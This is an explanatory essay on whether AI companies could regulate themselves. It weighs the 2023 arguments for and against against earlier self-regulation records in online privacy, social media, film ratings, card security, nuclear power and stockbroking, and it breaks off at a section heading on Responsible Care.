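# Could AI companies govern themselves? The policy arguments of 2023 and how they have held up

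## What self-regulation means, and who was building AI in early 2023

Under self-regulation, the companies in an industry write, apply and enforce their own rules, and breaking those rules carries no legal penalty. In 2023 governments had to decide whether to let AI companies regulate themselves. Miller (2024), in *We follow safety commitments, say US AI players. But is self-regulation enough?*, written for the trade news service MLex, recalled that the United States had for decades let technology companies largely police themselves for fear of stifling a lucrative industry. Congress had passed no law specifically regulating AI, so self-regulation would be the default unless lawmakers acted.

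### Who writes the rules, who checks and who punishes

Systems of business regulation differ mainly in who writes the rules, who checks compliance and who punishes violations. Under self-regulation, the industry does all three. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, gives a standard definition in *Identifying appropriate regulatory solutions* (2008): an industry administers a solution "without formal oversight from government or regulator".

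Advertising on British posters, newspapers and websites is an everyday example of self-regulation. An industry committee writes the advertising code, and the industry pays an independent body, the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), to investigate complaints. An advertiser that loses a case has to change or withdraw the ad. According to the ASA's *Self regulation and co regulation*, the industry supports this system because people who trust advertisements buy more, honest firms do not want to compete with dishonest ones, and a ruling costs less than a court case. In 2022 the ASA resolved 33,350 complaints, and its work led to the change or removal of 31,227 ads.

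The state still has a role here. Misleading advertising is also against the law, and the ASA can refer persistent offenders to Trading Standards, the public service that enforces consumer law. The OECD's *Industry Self-Regulation* (2015) reviewed 23 self-regulatory schemes and found that some government involvement of this sort is common. The difference between self-regulation and co-regulation is a matter of degree.

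In co-regulation, an industry body or the companies write the detailed rules, and a public authority approves them or enforces them by law. British television and radio advertising has worked this way since 2004. An industry committee drafts the code, and the ASA hears complaints under contract from Ofcom, which must approve major changes to the code and keeps overall legal responsibility. The ASA warns that an advertiser that ignores a ruling may be referred to Ofcom, which can take legal action. In *The Law and Policy of Online Privacy* (2011), the law professor Hirsch described another version in European privacy law. A country passed a general statute, and an industry drafted a code to put it into practice. Once the regulator had approved the code, a company that followed it had complied with the law.

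Under state regulation, the state sets and enforces the rules, and companies must follow them. Food hygiene rules, for example, are law, so a restaurant owner cannot opt out by declining to join a scheme. Council officers inspect restaurants, usually without an appointment. The Food Standards Agency's *Food safety inspections and enforcement* lists what an officer may do on finding a fault, from writing a letter to seizing the food, and in serious cases closing the premises or recommending prosecution.

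Self-regulation in AI has mostly taken the form of voluntary commitments, which are public promises by a company, often to a government, with no built-in penalty for breaking them. According to *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), the participating companies set the standards, and enforcement depends on reputation, contracts and pressure from other companies. None of these gives anyone the power to compel a company that never joined.

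The general case for self-regulation is older than AI, and Hirsch collected the arguments on both sides. Supporters say that companies know their own operations better than officials do, can see new technology coming, and will more readily accept rules from their peers. Critics say that companies will put profit first and write lenient rules, that an industry body without the power to fine has little control over its members, and that the public sees less of how the rules are made. They also say that some firms will stay out but still benefit from the better reputation that participating firms earn for the industry. The argument from expertise was clearly strong in AI, because the companies that had built the most capable systems held much of the knowledge about them. This also made it harder for anyone else to tell whether the companies were using that knowledge well.

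### The companies and their ties

ChatGPT and its rivals run on large language models. Britain's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), began a review of the technology in May 2023, and its *AI Foundation Models* (2023) explains how developers build these models. They start with a network of calculations containing billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. They gather hundreds or thousands of gigabytes of text, much of it from the public web, and cut it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Software then adjusts the parameters until the network is good at working out which tokens belong together. This stage is called pre-training. In the next stage, fine-tuning, people rate the model's answers, and further training makes the preferred kind more likely and false or harmful ones less likely. The developer can then keep the parameters on its own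 servers and sell access to the model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, or publish them so that anyone can download, run and change the model. Models with published parameters are now usually called open-weight, though texts from 2023 often call them "open source".

Pre-training takes a large number of specialised chips, and Nvidia was the main supplier. By the CMA's figures, Meta trained the largest version of its LLaMA model on 2,048 of them for 21 days, while Microsoft and Nvidia used 4,480 for 90 days on a joint model. The computing for training cost an estimated $1.3 million or so for OpenAI's GPT-3 and $10 million for Google's PaLM. Serving a finished model to the public takes further computing, and developers told the CMA that the amount is large at scale. The money investors put in gives a better idea of what it cost to keep competing. By August 2023 OpenAI had raised $11.3 billion, and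 two younger companies, Anthropic and Inflection, had raised $1.5 billion each.

A developer could get computing on this scale by building a data centre, using a public supercomputer or renting from a cloud company. Microsoft, Google and Amazon owned the large clouds, so a start-up competing at the top generally needed one of them as a supplier. The supplier often became an investor too. Microsoft invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, became its exclusive cloud provider and built OpenAI's models into its own products. Google supplied computing to Anthropic and took part in a $300 million funding round. Amazon made a similar arrangement with Anthropic later in 2023.

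The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) later found that these partnerships gave the cloud companies shares in the developers' equity and revenue, along with certain rights to be consulted, to exercise control and to exclude competitors. The FTC noted that all three cloud companies were also developing their own AI models. A safety promise from OpenAI was therefore a promise about technology inside Microsoft's products, and delaying a model could cost both companies money.

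The phrase "a few companies" was fair for what policy writers came to call frontier models, general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. On the tests that the CMA compared, GPT-4, Google's PaLM 2 and Anthropic's Claude scored highest. The phrase was much less fair for the technology as a whole. The CMA counted 160 models from some fifty organisations and partnerships, including universities and a research institute in Abu Dhabi, and anyone could freely obtain 68 of the models. Still, Google and its sister laboratory DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft had made 89 of the 160. The leak of LLaMA's parameters in March 2023 had also already put a strong model outside Meta's control.

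The number of companies matters because, as the OECD observed, a small group can run a scheme of common rules more easily than a large one. In the same review, the OECD warned that a few dominant members may run the scheme in their own favour.

### ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the request for a pause

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. By March 2023, Microsoft had added OpenAI's technology to its Bing search engine, Google had opened its own chatbot, Bard, and OpenAI had released GPT-4, a markedly more capable model. Legislators were now paying attention to how AI should be governed, which had mostly been a concern of specialists.

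In an open letter dated 22 March, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the Future of Life Institute called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute is a non-profit concerned with threats to human existence. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer. If the laboratories could not arrange it quickly, the letter said, governments should impose a moratorium. During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. Research on smaller or existing systems could continue.

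The signatories included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, as well as three researchers from DeepMind, according to the technology news site The Decoder. They described the laboratories as being in an "out-of-control race" and wrote of the decisions involved: "Such decisions must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders." OpenAI had written that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and the signatories replied that this point had come.

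The letter combined self-regulation and government regulation, the two approaches then in dispute. It first asked the companies to agree to restrain themselves, with governments stepping in if they did not. But its longer list of demands mostly called for action by public institutions: new AI regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, a system of audits and certification, and liability for harm.

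The laboratories did not pause. *How can we best navigate the frontier of AI regulation?*, a World Economic Forum article from that September, held that nobody had expected them to, and that the letter was meant to bring concern about AI into the mainstream and had succeeded. That is a generous reading of the letter's purpose, since the text plainly asks for a pause. It is more accurate about the letter's effect, because people spent the following months arguing more about its list of demands than about the six-month pause.

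### Licences, audits, liability and what each side assumed

Three of the tools under discussion in 2023 differ in when they act.

Licensing applies before release. It makes an activity unlawful without permission from a public authority, which can later withdraw that permission. At a US Senate hearing in May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed licences for the most powerful models.

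In a third-party audit, someone outside the company checks its systems or conduct against a stated standard, mainly during operation. The auditor can find a fault before it hurts anyone, but needs access to do so, and needs a law or contract to make the company act on the findings.

Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm after it happens. Under strict liability, the duty applies even if nobody was careless. The prospect of paying also gives developers a reason to take care beforehand.

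A government can combine these tools, and companies can hire auditors even when no law requires it. In 2023, people disagreed about how much to rely on each tool, and their answers depended on beliefs about companies, markets and governments that few of them had tested on AI. Six questions make those beliefs explicit.

1. **Do only a few companies have the technology?** Promises from a handful of firms, or licences for them, cover the danger only if others cannot build or copy comparable models.
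2. **Do the companies know the risks of their systems, and do they disclose them?** The signatories of the pause letter believed that nobody, including the creators, could understand or reliably control the most powerful ones.
3. **Will the companies' promises survive competition?** A firm that holds back a model for more testing may lose customers to one that does not.
4. **Can outsiders check what the companies do?** An auditor who sees only what the company chooses to show is in a weak position to contradict it.
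5. **Can anyone trace a harm to its source and make the responsible party pay?** One company may train a model, another may build it into a product and a third person may misuse it.
6. **Can governments run the alternative?** A licensing authority needs staff who understand the technology, and it has to avoid regulatory capture, the shaping of rules or of a regulator to serve the companies under regulation.

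## Online privacy and social media: how self-regulation went from 1998 to 2022

Critics of the AI companies in 2023 argued mostly from two precedents, online privacy and social media, where American companies had largely written their own rules for about twenty-five years. Self-regulation can fail in four ways: companies may not join, the standards may be too weak, no one may check whether companies comply, or breaking the rules may have no consequences. The right remedy depends on which failure occurred, since better auditing has no effect on a company that never joined.

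### Three surveys of websites, 1998 to 2000

When Americans began shopping online in the mid-1990s, their government decided to wait before making rules. The economist Robert Litan wrote that policymakers' "first instinct should be to rely on markets and technology" (quoted in *Dutch Treat?*, 2021). The FTC, which polices unfair and deceptive business conduct, took a similar view. *Privacy Self Regulation* (Hoofnagle, 2005), a critical history for the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaigning group, recounts that the FTC called self-regulation "the least intrusive and most efficient means" of protecting privacy while the technology was changing so fast. The FTC also thought that companies had their own reason to protect privacy, because shoppers would spend more on websites they trusted.

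The FTC judged websites by four principles that government agencies had been developing since 1973. Notice means telling visitors what information the site collects and what happens to it. Choice means letting them refuse further uses of that information, such as marketing. Access means letting them see and correct their records, and security means taking reasonable steps to protect those records.

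In March 1998, forty FTC staff spent two weeks going through more than 1,400 websites for the agency's first survey. Of the 674 commercial sites in the general sample, 92% collected personal information, 14% gave any notice of their practices and about 2% had a full privacy policy. Of 212 children's sites, 89% collected information from children, and fewer than 10% gave parents any control over it. The commissioners asked Congress for a law on children's data, which passed that year, but gave industry more time on adults' data.

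Mary Culnan, a business professor at Georgetown University, ran the next survey in 1999. Far more sites now posted something about privacy, but only a tenth touched on all four principles. In the FTC's *Self-Regulation and Privacy Online* (1999), a majority of commissioners again recommended patience. But Commissioner Sheila Anthony thought it might be time for a federal law, because notice was not enough "if the privacy practices themselves are toothless".

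FTC staff went further in the survey for *Privacy Online* (2000), examining a random sample of 335 US commercial sites with at least 39,000 visitors a month, along with 91 of the 100 busiest. One group printed everything each site had posted about privacy and recorded whether the site collected personal information. Another looked for outside companies placing cookies, small files that let a company recognise a returning browser. A third scored the printed statements against the four principles.

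| Survey | Sites with any privacy statement | Same, among the busiest sites | Sites covering all four principles, at least in part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 (FTC) | 14% | 71% | not asked |
| 1999 (Culnan) | 66% | 93% | 10% |
| 2000 (FTC) | 88% | 100% | 20% |

The jump from 14% to 66% overstates the change, because Culnan sampled only busy sites, while the FTC's 14% came from commercial sites in general. But the trend was real, and defenders of self-regulation could fairly cite it. Posting a privacy statement had become normal within two years, without a general law.

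The content of those statements was much less impressive. FTC staff counted a line such as "This is a secure order form" as a privacy statement. To meet the standard for notice, a site needed only a privacy policy that included something about what it collected, how it used the information and whether it passed any on. Even by this lenient standard, only one site in five covered all four principles, and 41% covered notice and choice. The staff also did not test whether the sites kept their promises.

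In May 2000 the FTC voted 3–2 to ask Congress for a privacy law. The law would have set the four principles as a legal minimum, let an agency write the details and left part of the work to industry programmes, a form of co-regulation. The majority's main complaint was that too few companies had joined such programmes. Some leading companies had adopted good practices, but only 8% of sites in the random sample displayed a seal from any self-regulatory programme, and the majority no longer believed that the rest would follow. The FTC could act against a company that broke its own privacy policy but generally could not require a company to have one, so a site ran less legal risk if it promised nothing.

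Congress did not pass the law. Timothy Muris, who became FTC chairman in 2001, chose to enforce existing law instead of seeking new legislation. States eventually acted before Congress did. Miller counted 20 states, including California, that passed consumer data laws between 2018 and late 2024.

Hoofnagle's best evidence that a law would have worked better is the history of do-not-call lists. The Direct Marketing Association, a trade body, ran a list of people who did not want sales calls. Only its members had to respect the list, and consumers had to write a letter or pay a fee to sign up online. In 17 years, 4.8 million people signed up. The FTC then opened its free Do Not Call Registry, which covered far more telemarketers. People enrolled 10 million numbers on the first day and more than 80 million by 2005.

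The law professor Eric Goldman was unconvinced, replying in *EPIC Report on Privacy Self-Regulation* (2005) that privacy advocates have to reckon with how little most consumers do to protect their own privacy. The Do Not Call registry is a partial answer, since huge numbers of people signed up once it was easy. But most people never notice a cookie, whereas a phone ringing at dinner is hard to miss.

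### The programmes that industry set up

Advertising networks place ads on thousands of websites and can follow one browser across all of them. In 1999 the ad network DoubleClick planned to combine its browsing records with a database of customers' offline purchases, and the FTC investigated. That November, the industry announced the Network Advertising Initiative (NAI) at a government workshop. Under the initiative, networks would let people opt out of this tracking.

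*Many Failures* (Gellman and Dixon, 2011), a report for the consumer research group World Privacy Forum, followed the NAI and seven other privacy efforts. The NAI began with 12 companies, a fraction of the industry, and by 2002 it had two. Its standard was also weak, because people opted out by keeping a special cookie on their computers, and anyone who deleted their cookies to protect their privacy also deleted the opt-out. The NAI handed enforcement to TRUSTe, a certification body that was an NAI member for a year. Gellman and Dixon found no evidence that anyone had carried out the audits the NAI's rules required.

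Data brokers, which sell personal records, had set up a similar body, the Individual Reference Services Group, in 1997. Its 14 members included Equifax, Experian and LexisNexis. The group's weak point was its standard, which let people opt out of the sale of their information to the "general public". According to Hoofnagle, the brokers did not count any of their customers as the general public. The group closed in September 2001, saying that a new financial privacy law had made it unnecessary. Gellman and Dixon point out that the law did not cover the group's members.

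The histories describe the same cycle in most of these programmes. Companies founded them when the FTC or Congress threatened to regulate, and lost interest when the threat faded. The NAI revived around 2008, when the FTC took up online advertising again. Both histories come from people who wanted stronger rules, but the membership figures and closing dates do not depend on their opinions. The dates also support a more favourable reading, in which companies do act for as long as the threat of a law is believable.

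BBBOnLine, which the Better Business Bureaus started in 1998, was the strictest programme. It reviewed applicants in detail, ran a complaints service and published statistics on it. By 2000 it had licensed its privacy seal to 244 companies, and in 2007 it stopped taking applications. Gellman and Dixon suspect that its demands put companies off. If so, the organisers of a voluntary scheme have to choose between a demanding standard and a large membership, which lawmakers don't have to do because companies can't opt out of a law.

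Government involvement alone did not ensure that companies followed the rules. From 2000, American companies could receive personal data from Europe by certifying each year to the US Department of Commerce that they followed the Safe Harbor privacy rules. Three studies between 2001 and 2008 found that many certified companies did not meet the rules, and Gellman and Dixon found little sign that the department checked. They were less harsh about the industry programmes under the 1998 children's privacy law. The FTC approves each of these programmes, and members must meet the same legal standard as everyone else.

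Advertisers and their allies still defended the voluntary approach. *Benefits and Limitations of Industry Self-Regulation for Online Behavioral Advertising* (2011), from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, called self-regulation essential to protecting privacy in behavioral advertising. That view was then being tested through Do Not Track, a proposal for browsers to send each website a short signal asking it not to follow the user. FTC staff had backed the idea in 2010 and thought that either a law or strong self-regulation could deliver it.

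Browser makers quickly added the Do Not Track signal, but it had no effect unless the companies receiving it agreed to respond. From 2011 the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the web, hosted talks among advertisers, browser makers and privacy groups. They could not agree on what counted as tracking, or on whether a browser could send the signal without the user having chosen it, as Microsoft's did from 2012. The main advertising alliance left the talks in 2013, and the consortium closed the group in 2019. Do Not Track never became a common standard, so the questions of how to check compliance and penalize violations hardly came up.

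### What the TRUSTe seal was worth

TRUSTe was the first and best-known privacy seal for websites, and more than 1,200 sites displayed it by 2000. A site paid up to $7,999 a year and largely assessed its own practices before it could display the seal. In principle, visitors could use the seal to tell careful sites from careless ones.

In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (2009), the economist Benjamin Edelman compared TRUSTe's membership list with ratings of about half a million popular websites from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested sites automatically. Its software gave each site a fresh email address and counted the junk mail that followed. It also installed the programs on offer and scanned for spyware. Of the 924 sites with TRUSTe's seal, 50 (5.4%) failed, compared with 2.5% of the sites without it.

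A seal should raise a visitor's confidence only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones:

P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy)

In Edelman's data, untrustworthy sites were more likely to have the seal: 0.38% of them had it, compared with about 0.17% of trustworthy sites. Edelman attributed this to adverse selection, a term from the economics of insurance, where the people most eager to buy a policy are often the worst risks. A dubious website gains more from looking respectable than a famous one does, so if the certifier hardly checks, dubious sites will apply in greater numbers. The certifier has little reason to turn them away, because it earns a fee only when it grants a seal.

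The result needs some care because Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, and SiteAdvisor looked for spam and spyware, which TRUSTe's rules mostly did not cover. A site could send hundreds of emails a week without breaking a TRUSTe rule. The result therefore partly reflects a weak standard, as well as weak checking. The gap narrowed but remained when Edelman looked only at sites with sign-up forms or downloads, to test whether sites with seals did worse simply because they were more complicated and had more ways to fail.

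TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of the study, saying that 12% of applicants did not earn the seal and that every certified site had to change something first. Those figures concern screening before certification. Edelman's evidence about what happened afterwards is harder to answer. TRUSTe had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and had not required any member to change anything in response. It had reported only two revoked certificates in ten years.

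BBBOnLine's privacy seal did better in the same data. Only 3 of its 287 sites, about 1%, failed. With so few sites the difference could be chance, but it fits with BBBOnLine's more thorough review of applicants.

In November 2014, the FTC charged that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual reviews it had promised to make of its members between 2006 and January 2013. The FTC also charged that TRUSTe had let clients go on describing it as a non-profit after it became for-profit in 2008. TRUSTe settled without admitting wrongdoing, paid $200,000 and called the lapses isolated. Consumer groups thought the sum was far too low to deter anyone. According to MediaPost's *TRUSTe Finalizes Settlement With FTC*, the FTC replied that it was a significant part of what TRUSTe had earned from the reviews it did not do. The FTC (2015) made the order final the following March, some nine years after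 the first missed review. TRUSTe, a private certifier, faced a penalty for neglecting its checks only because a public agency could treat a broken promise as deception.

### Facebook and its assessors

In November 2011 Facebook settled FTC charges that it had deceived its users. According to EPIC's chronology of the case, *Facebook’s 2011 FTC Consent Order*, when people restricted their posts to "Friends Only", Facebook still shared those posts with any apps their friends had installed, a practice that became important later.

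Facebook paid no fine because the FTC had no power to impose one for a first offence of this kind. Law Journal Newsletters (2011) reported that breaching the settlement, however, could cost $16,000 per violation per day. Facebook also had to run a privacy programme and have outsiders assess it every two years for 20 years. The legal order meant this was no longer pure self-regulation, but Facebook still wrote the programme and chose the standard it was assessed against. The case is therefore a good test of outside assessment on a company's own terms.

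David Vladeck, then the FTC's head of consumer protection, said that auditors would make sure Facebook and Google, which was under a similar order, were meeting the commitments in their privacy policies. Gray (2018), in *Understanding and Improving Privacy "Audits" under FTC Orders*, read the published assessments and found that they were much more modest. The company's managers first wrote statements about its privacy controls. The assessor then looked for evidence that these controls existed and certified that they worked, using the managers' own statements as the standard.

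Google's assessment covered seven points, such as whether it had a written privacy programme and employees working on it. The evidence included a published privacy policy and some staff training. Gray quotes a security expert who compares this kind of certificate to a high jump in which the athlete designs the bar. Another expert says an assessor would check that the company has a rule against weak passwords, whereas an auditor would try to set a weak password. According to MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations*, companies could change the criteria between assessments, as Facebook did. Under the accountants' standards that applied, a written policy was often enough evidence.

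The accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) assessed Facebook for the two years to February 2017 and concluded that its privacy controls were "operating with sufficient effectiveness" (EPIC, 2018). By then Cambridge Analytica, a political data firm, had obtained data on 87 million Facebook users, most of whom had never used the app that collected it but had friends who did. AP's *Audit Clears Facebook Despite Cambridge Analytica Leaks* (2018) noted that Facebook knew of the improper data-gathering during the period PwC was assessing. It is unclear whether Facebook told PwC.

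The app used access that Facebook had deliberately given developers, so nobody had to break in. It collected people's data through their friends, a route the FTC had described in 2011. An assessor checking a list of management's controls had no particular reason to ask where the data went next, and one of Gray's criticisms is that the assessments did not trace the flow of personal information or establish whether users had agreed to it. In fairness to PwC, most of the harvesting took place before the period it was assessing. Facebook's handling of the matter once it knew did fall within that period, and the FTC (2019) later alleged that Facebook had done too little about apps it knew were breaking its rules.

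The penalty also failed for a long time. According to EPIC, the FTC did not charge Facebook with any violation of the order between 2012 and 2018, despite numerous complaints. In July 2019 the FTC announced a $5 billion penalty and a new order, which required the assessor to gather facts and take samples independently and Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to certify compliance every quarter. The FTC (2019) warned that a false certificate could bring civil and criminal penalties on whoever signed it.

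The first assessment under the new order, in 2021, was more critical. Protti (2021), Facebook's chief privacy officer for product, wrote in *Completing a Six-Month Independent Privacy Assessment* that the agreement had already improved nearly every part of the company's privacy work. But the new assessor, the consulting firm Protiviti, found "gaps and weaknesses", according to MLex's *Facebook's comprehensive privacy improvements after US FTC order had gaps and weaknesses*. Facebook and the FTC blacked out the details before releasing the document. Facebook's programme had also changed by then, so the assessment is not directly comparable with PwC's work. Still, an assessor who had to collect evidence reported problems. EPIC's complaint shifted to the order itself, which in its view did not address the underlying business practices.

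### Section 230 and the rules for what people post

The FTC could enforce Facebook's privacy promises, but American law left companies much freer in how they handled users' posts. Section 230, which Congress passed in 1996, shields online services from most liability for content that others supply.

In 1991 a federal court found that the online service CompuServe was not liable for a defamatory newsletter it carried, because it had not reviewed the contents. Four years later a New York court held that its rival Prodigy could be liable for a user's post, partly because Prodigy moderated its message boards. A company that moderated its service therefore faced more legal risk than one that did not. Two members of Congress, Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden, wrote Section 230 to remove that risk. It bars courts from treating a service as the publisher of what its users post, and it protects services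 that remove material in good faith.

In 1997 a federal appeals court read Section 230's liability shield broadly, applying it even when someone had told the service that a post was false. The exceptions include federal criminal law, intellectual property and, since 2018, sex trafficking. Outside those exceptions, a social media company's rules on harassment or false rumours are close to pure self-regulation. The company can drop them when it likes, and a user harmed by a post will rarely win damages from the company. Whether the shield also covers text that an AI model writes is disputed.

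Defenders of this arrangement argue that the modern internet could hardly have grown without it. A website that publishes millions of reviews or videos cannot check each one beforehand, and a start-up could not survive lawsuits over even a small share of them. Growth in those years was certainly fast, and the FTC's report of 2000 put American online advertising at $267 million in 1996 and $4.6 billion in 1999. These figures do not show how much of the growth came from light regulation and how much from cheaper computers and plentiful investment. But it is at least clear how Section 230 could have helped, because it removed legal costs that would have risen with every post.

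The case that light rules helped online business grow is weaker for privacy. Retailers could sell books online without selling their customers' addresses, and the FTC cited an estimate that privacy worries may have cost online retailers as much as $2.8 billion in sales in 1999. Light rules may have held back some of the growth that their defenders credited to them.

Section 230 also kept outsiders from learning much about what the companies knew, because courts dismissed many lawsuits before the companies had to hand over internal documents. Much of what the public did learn came from a leak in 2021, when Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, gave lawmakers in the United States, Britain and the European Union internal documents that she said showed the company putting profit ahead of children's safety. Congress held hearings but left the law's basic protection from lawsuits in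 place. By May 2023, senators were saying that they had failed on social media and should not repeat the mistake with AI.

### The European code on disinformation

In October 2018 the European Union got Facebook, Google, Twitter, the browser maker Mozilla and several advertising bodies to sign the Code of Practice on Disinformation, a set of voluntary commitments on false and misleading content. They promised to cut off advertising money to those who spread such content, label political advertisements, act against fake accounts, help users find reliable sources and give researchers data. Microsoft and TikTok joined later.

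At first, the code's members included all the largest platforms, but the standard and the checking were weak. Each company chose which commitments applied to its services, reported on its own progress, and faced no penalty for falling short. The European Commission, the EU's executive, reviewed the code in September 2020 and found that companies applied it unevenly across platforms and countries. They had no shared definitions of key terms and no common measures for comparing companies. For example, a company could report how many accounts it had removed, but outsiders had no way to tell how many it had missed.

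The companies and the Commission rewrote the code in June 2022. The new version had 34 signatories, 44 commitments and 128 specific measures, and it called for country-by-country figures. Meanwhile, lawmakers were finishing the Digital Services Act, which obliges very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create, including disinformation. The plan was for the code to become a recognised way of meeting that duty, which would turn self-regulation into co-regulation.

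Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022. In February 2023, when the signatories published their first reports under the new code, the Commission singled out Twitter's report for its lack of data. Twitter left the code at the end of May. Because the code was voluntary, Twitter faced no penalty for leaving. Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible, pointed out that the legal duties would still apply. They took effect for the largest platforms, including Twitter, on 25 August 2023, with fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

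## Industries where self-regulation worked better, and the conditions behind it

Twitter could leave the European code without penalty. Self-regulation has a better record in some other industries, such as film ratings, payment cards, nuclear power and stockbroking, where a company that defies the common rules can lose its insurance or even its right to trade.

### Film and video game ratings

American film studios began regulating themselves to keep government censors away. Chicago passed a film censorship law in 1907, other cities and states followed, and in 1915 the Supreme Court upheld Ohio's law. The studios founded a trade association in 1922, but producers largely ignored its guidelines, as the business professors Cusumano, Gawer and Yoffie recount in *Can Self-Regulation Save Digital Platforms?* (2021). The association adopted a stricter code in 1930 but enforced it loosely until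 Catholic groups threatened boycotts. It then introduced fines of $25,000, and by 1945 its censors oversaw 95% of American films.

In 1968 the association replaced the code with age ratings. A paid panel of parents watches each film and recommends a rating. Today the ratings run from G, for all ages, to NC-17, for adults only. No law requires a rating, but studios submit their films because most cinema chains will not show an unrated one.

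Video game companies followed in the 1990s, under a more direct threat. Senator Joseph Lieberman introduced a bill for a government ratings commission and warned the companies that he would push it through unless they acted first. In 1994 the industry set up the Entertainment Software Rating Board. To get a rating, a publisher paid $500 and sent in a tape of its game's most graphic scenes. The board can fine a publisher up to $1 million for submitting misleading material, and it audits shops to see whether they check customers' ages. Console makers and large retailers generally refuse unrated games.

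The FTC tested the age checks by sending unaccompanied teenagers into shops. The share who could buy a game rated for ages 17 and over fell from 85% in 2000 to 13% in 2013. By then the threat of law had mostly gone, because in 2011 the Supreme Court had struck down a Californian ban on selling violent games to minors. The shops kept checking, perhaps because it cost them few sales.

The ratings are less impressive. Cusumano and colleagues cite one study that found more gun violence in PG-13 films, which children can see alone, than in R-rated films. Another found that American raters were more lenient than foreign government regulators towards violent films that appeal to teenagers. PG-13 films earned 48% of American box office revenue between 1995 and 2020, so the studios have much to gain from this leniency. The association keeps the full rating process secret, which makes it hard for outsiders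 to challenge a decision.

### The card industry's security standard

A shop that stores card numbers carelessly can expose its customers' banks to fraud. In 2004 Visa, Mastercard and other card networks agreed on common security rules, the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, and two years later founded a council to maintain them. A merchant must, for example, encrypt card numbers that it sends over public networks and limit which employees can see them.

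The card networks enforce the standard through contracts. Visa has a contract with the shop's bank, and the bank has one with the shop. If the shop breaks the rules, Visa can fine the bank, which passes the cost on to the shop. The largest merchants need a formal assessment every year, usually from an outside firm that they pay, while small ones mostly assess themselves with a questionnaire.

Merchants most fear losing the ability to take cards, which gives the card networks great power over them. Visa and Mastercard used that power in December 2020, in a case unrelated to data security. After the *New York Times* reported that the video site Pornhub carried recordings of rape and child abuse, they said they would stop processing payments there. Within a week, according to Cusumano and colleagues, Pornhub had barred unverified users from uploading and removed almost 9 million of its 13.5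 million videos. Senators had also introduced a bill against such sites, but no law could have passed that quickly.

The assessments are weaker than the penalties. The retailer Target passed its assessment in September 2013, and within three months thieves had stolen about 40 million card numbers from its systems. As with Facebook's privacy assessments, passing was poor evidence that nothing was going wrong.

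### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential commission that investigated wanted stricter government regulation and also told the industry to set and police its own standards. That December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

About every two years, an INPO team of around twenty people, some on loan from other utilities, spends two weeks at each plant. INPO has traditionally graded plants from 1, the best, to 5. It does not publish the grades, but it has read them out at a closed annual meeting of the utilities' chief executives, where the head of a badly graded plant had to explain what went wrong. A poor grade also raises the plant's insurance premium. The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors and can shut them down, serves as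 a backstop to INPO. The NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* describes the arrangement as unusual because the utilities oversee INPO and have also given it the authority to press them for changes.

INPO needed the NRC's help at Peach Bottom, another plant in Pennsylvania. INPO's president, Zack Pate, set out the history in a January 1988 letter to the plant's owner, Philadelphia Electric, and an executive there forwarded it to the NRC (Austin, 1988). INPO had found declining performance in December 1984 and gave the plant its lowest grade a year later. Pate wrote to the chief executive and met him privately, but the company's managers stayed defensive. The NRC ordered the plant to shut down on 31 March 1987, more than two years after INPO first found serious trouble, following reports that operators were sleeping on shift. Engineers from General Electric, whom the company had brought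 in to make the operators more professional, had gone to the NRC after failing to get managers to act. INPO's criticism later contributed to several of the company's top executives losing their jobs.

The industry's safety record improved a great deal. Wallace (2011), a former utility executive, reported in *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)* that a typical plant in the 1980s ran at 63% of capacity and had seven automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2011 the figures were 91% and zero, and radiation exposure had fallen to a sixth of its earlier level. It is hard to say how much of this was due to INPO. Every nuclear utility joined, so there are no non-members to compare, and utilities also had a financial reason to improve because a plant earns more when it runs without interruption.

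INPO still calls itself a self-regulator. In the interview *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026), INPO's executive vice president said that a serious event at any plant would cause trouble for the entire industry, newcomers included. A shared reputation is easier to protect when the same few utilities own all the plants, but at the time of the interview INPO had had little contact with some of the companies designing new reactors, and it was drafting confidentiality agreements with developers who worried about their trade secrets.

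### Stockbrokers and FINRA

In 1938 Congress allowed American stockbrokers to regulate themselves under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In 2007 the brokers' association merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange to form the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit organisation funded by the firms it regulates. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, modelled the AI body he proposed in 2026 on FINRA.

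FINRA writes rules, examines firms, and can fine, suspend or expel them. Almost any firm that trades securities for the public has to belong, so leaving generally means giving up that business. The SEC approves most of FINRA's rules, inspects FINRA itself and hears appeals against its penalties. This makes FINRA a case of co-regulation, although people often cite it as a success for self-regulation.

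Even with two layers of supervision, FINRA and the SEC both missed the vast investment fraud that Bernard Madoff, who had held senior posts in the brokers' association, ran for years until it collapsed in 2008. The law also limits the handing of such power to a private body. In November 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a broker before the SEC had a chance to review the decision, because it found that unsupervised expulsion was probably unconstitutional.

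### Responsible Care, a scheme without penalties

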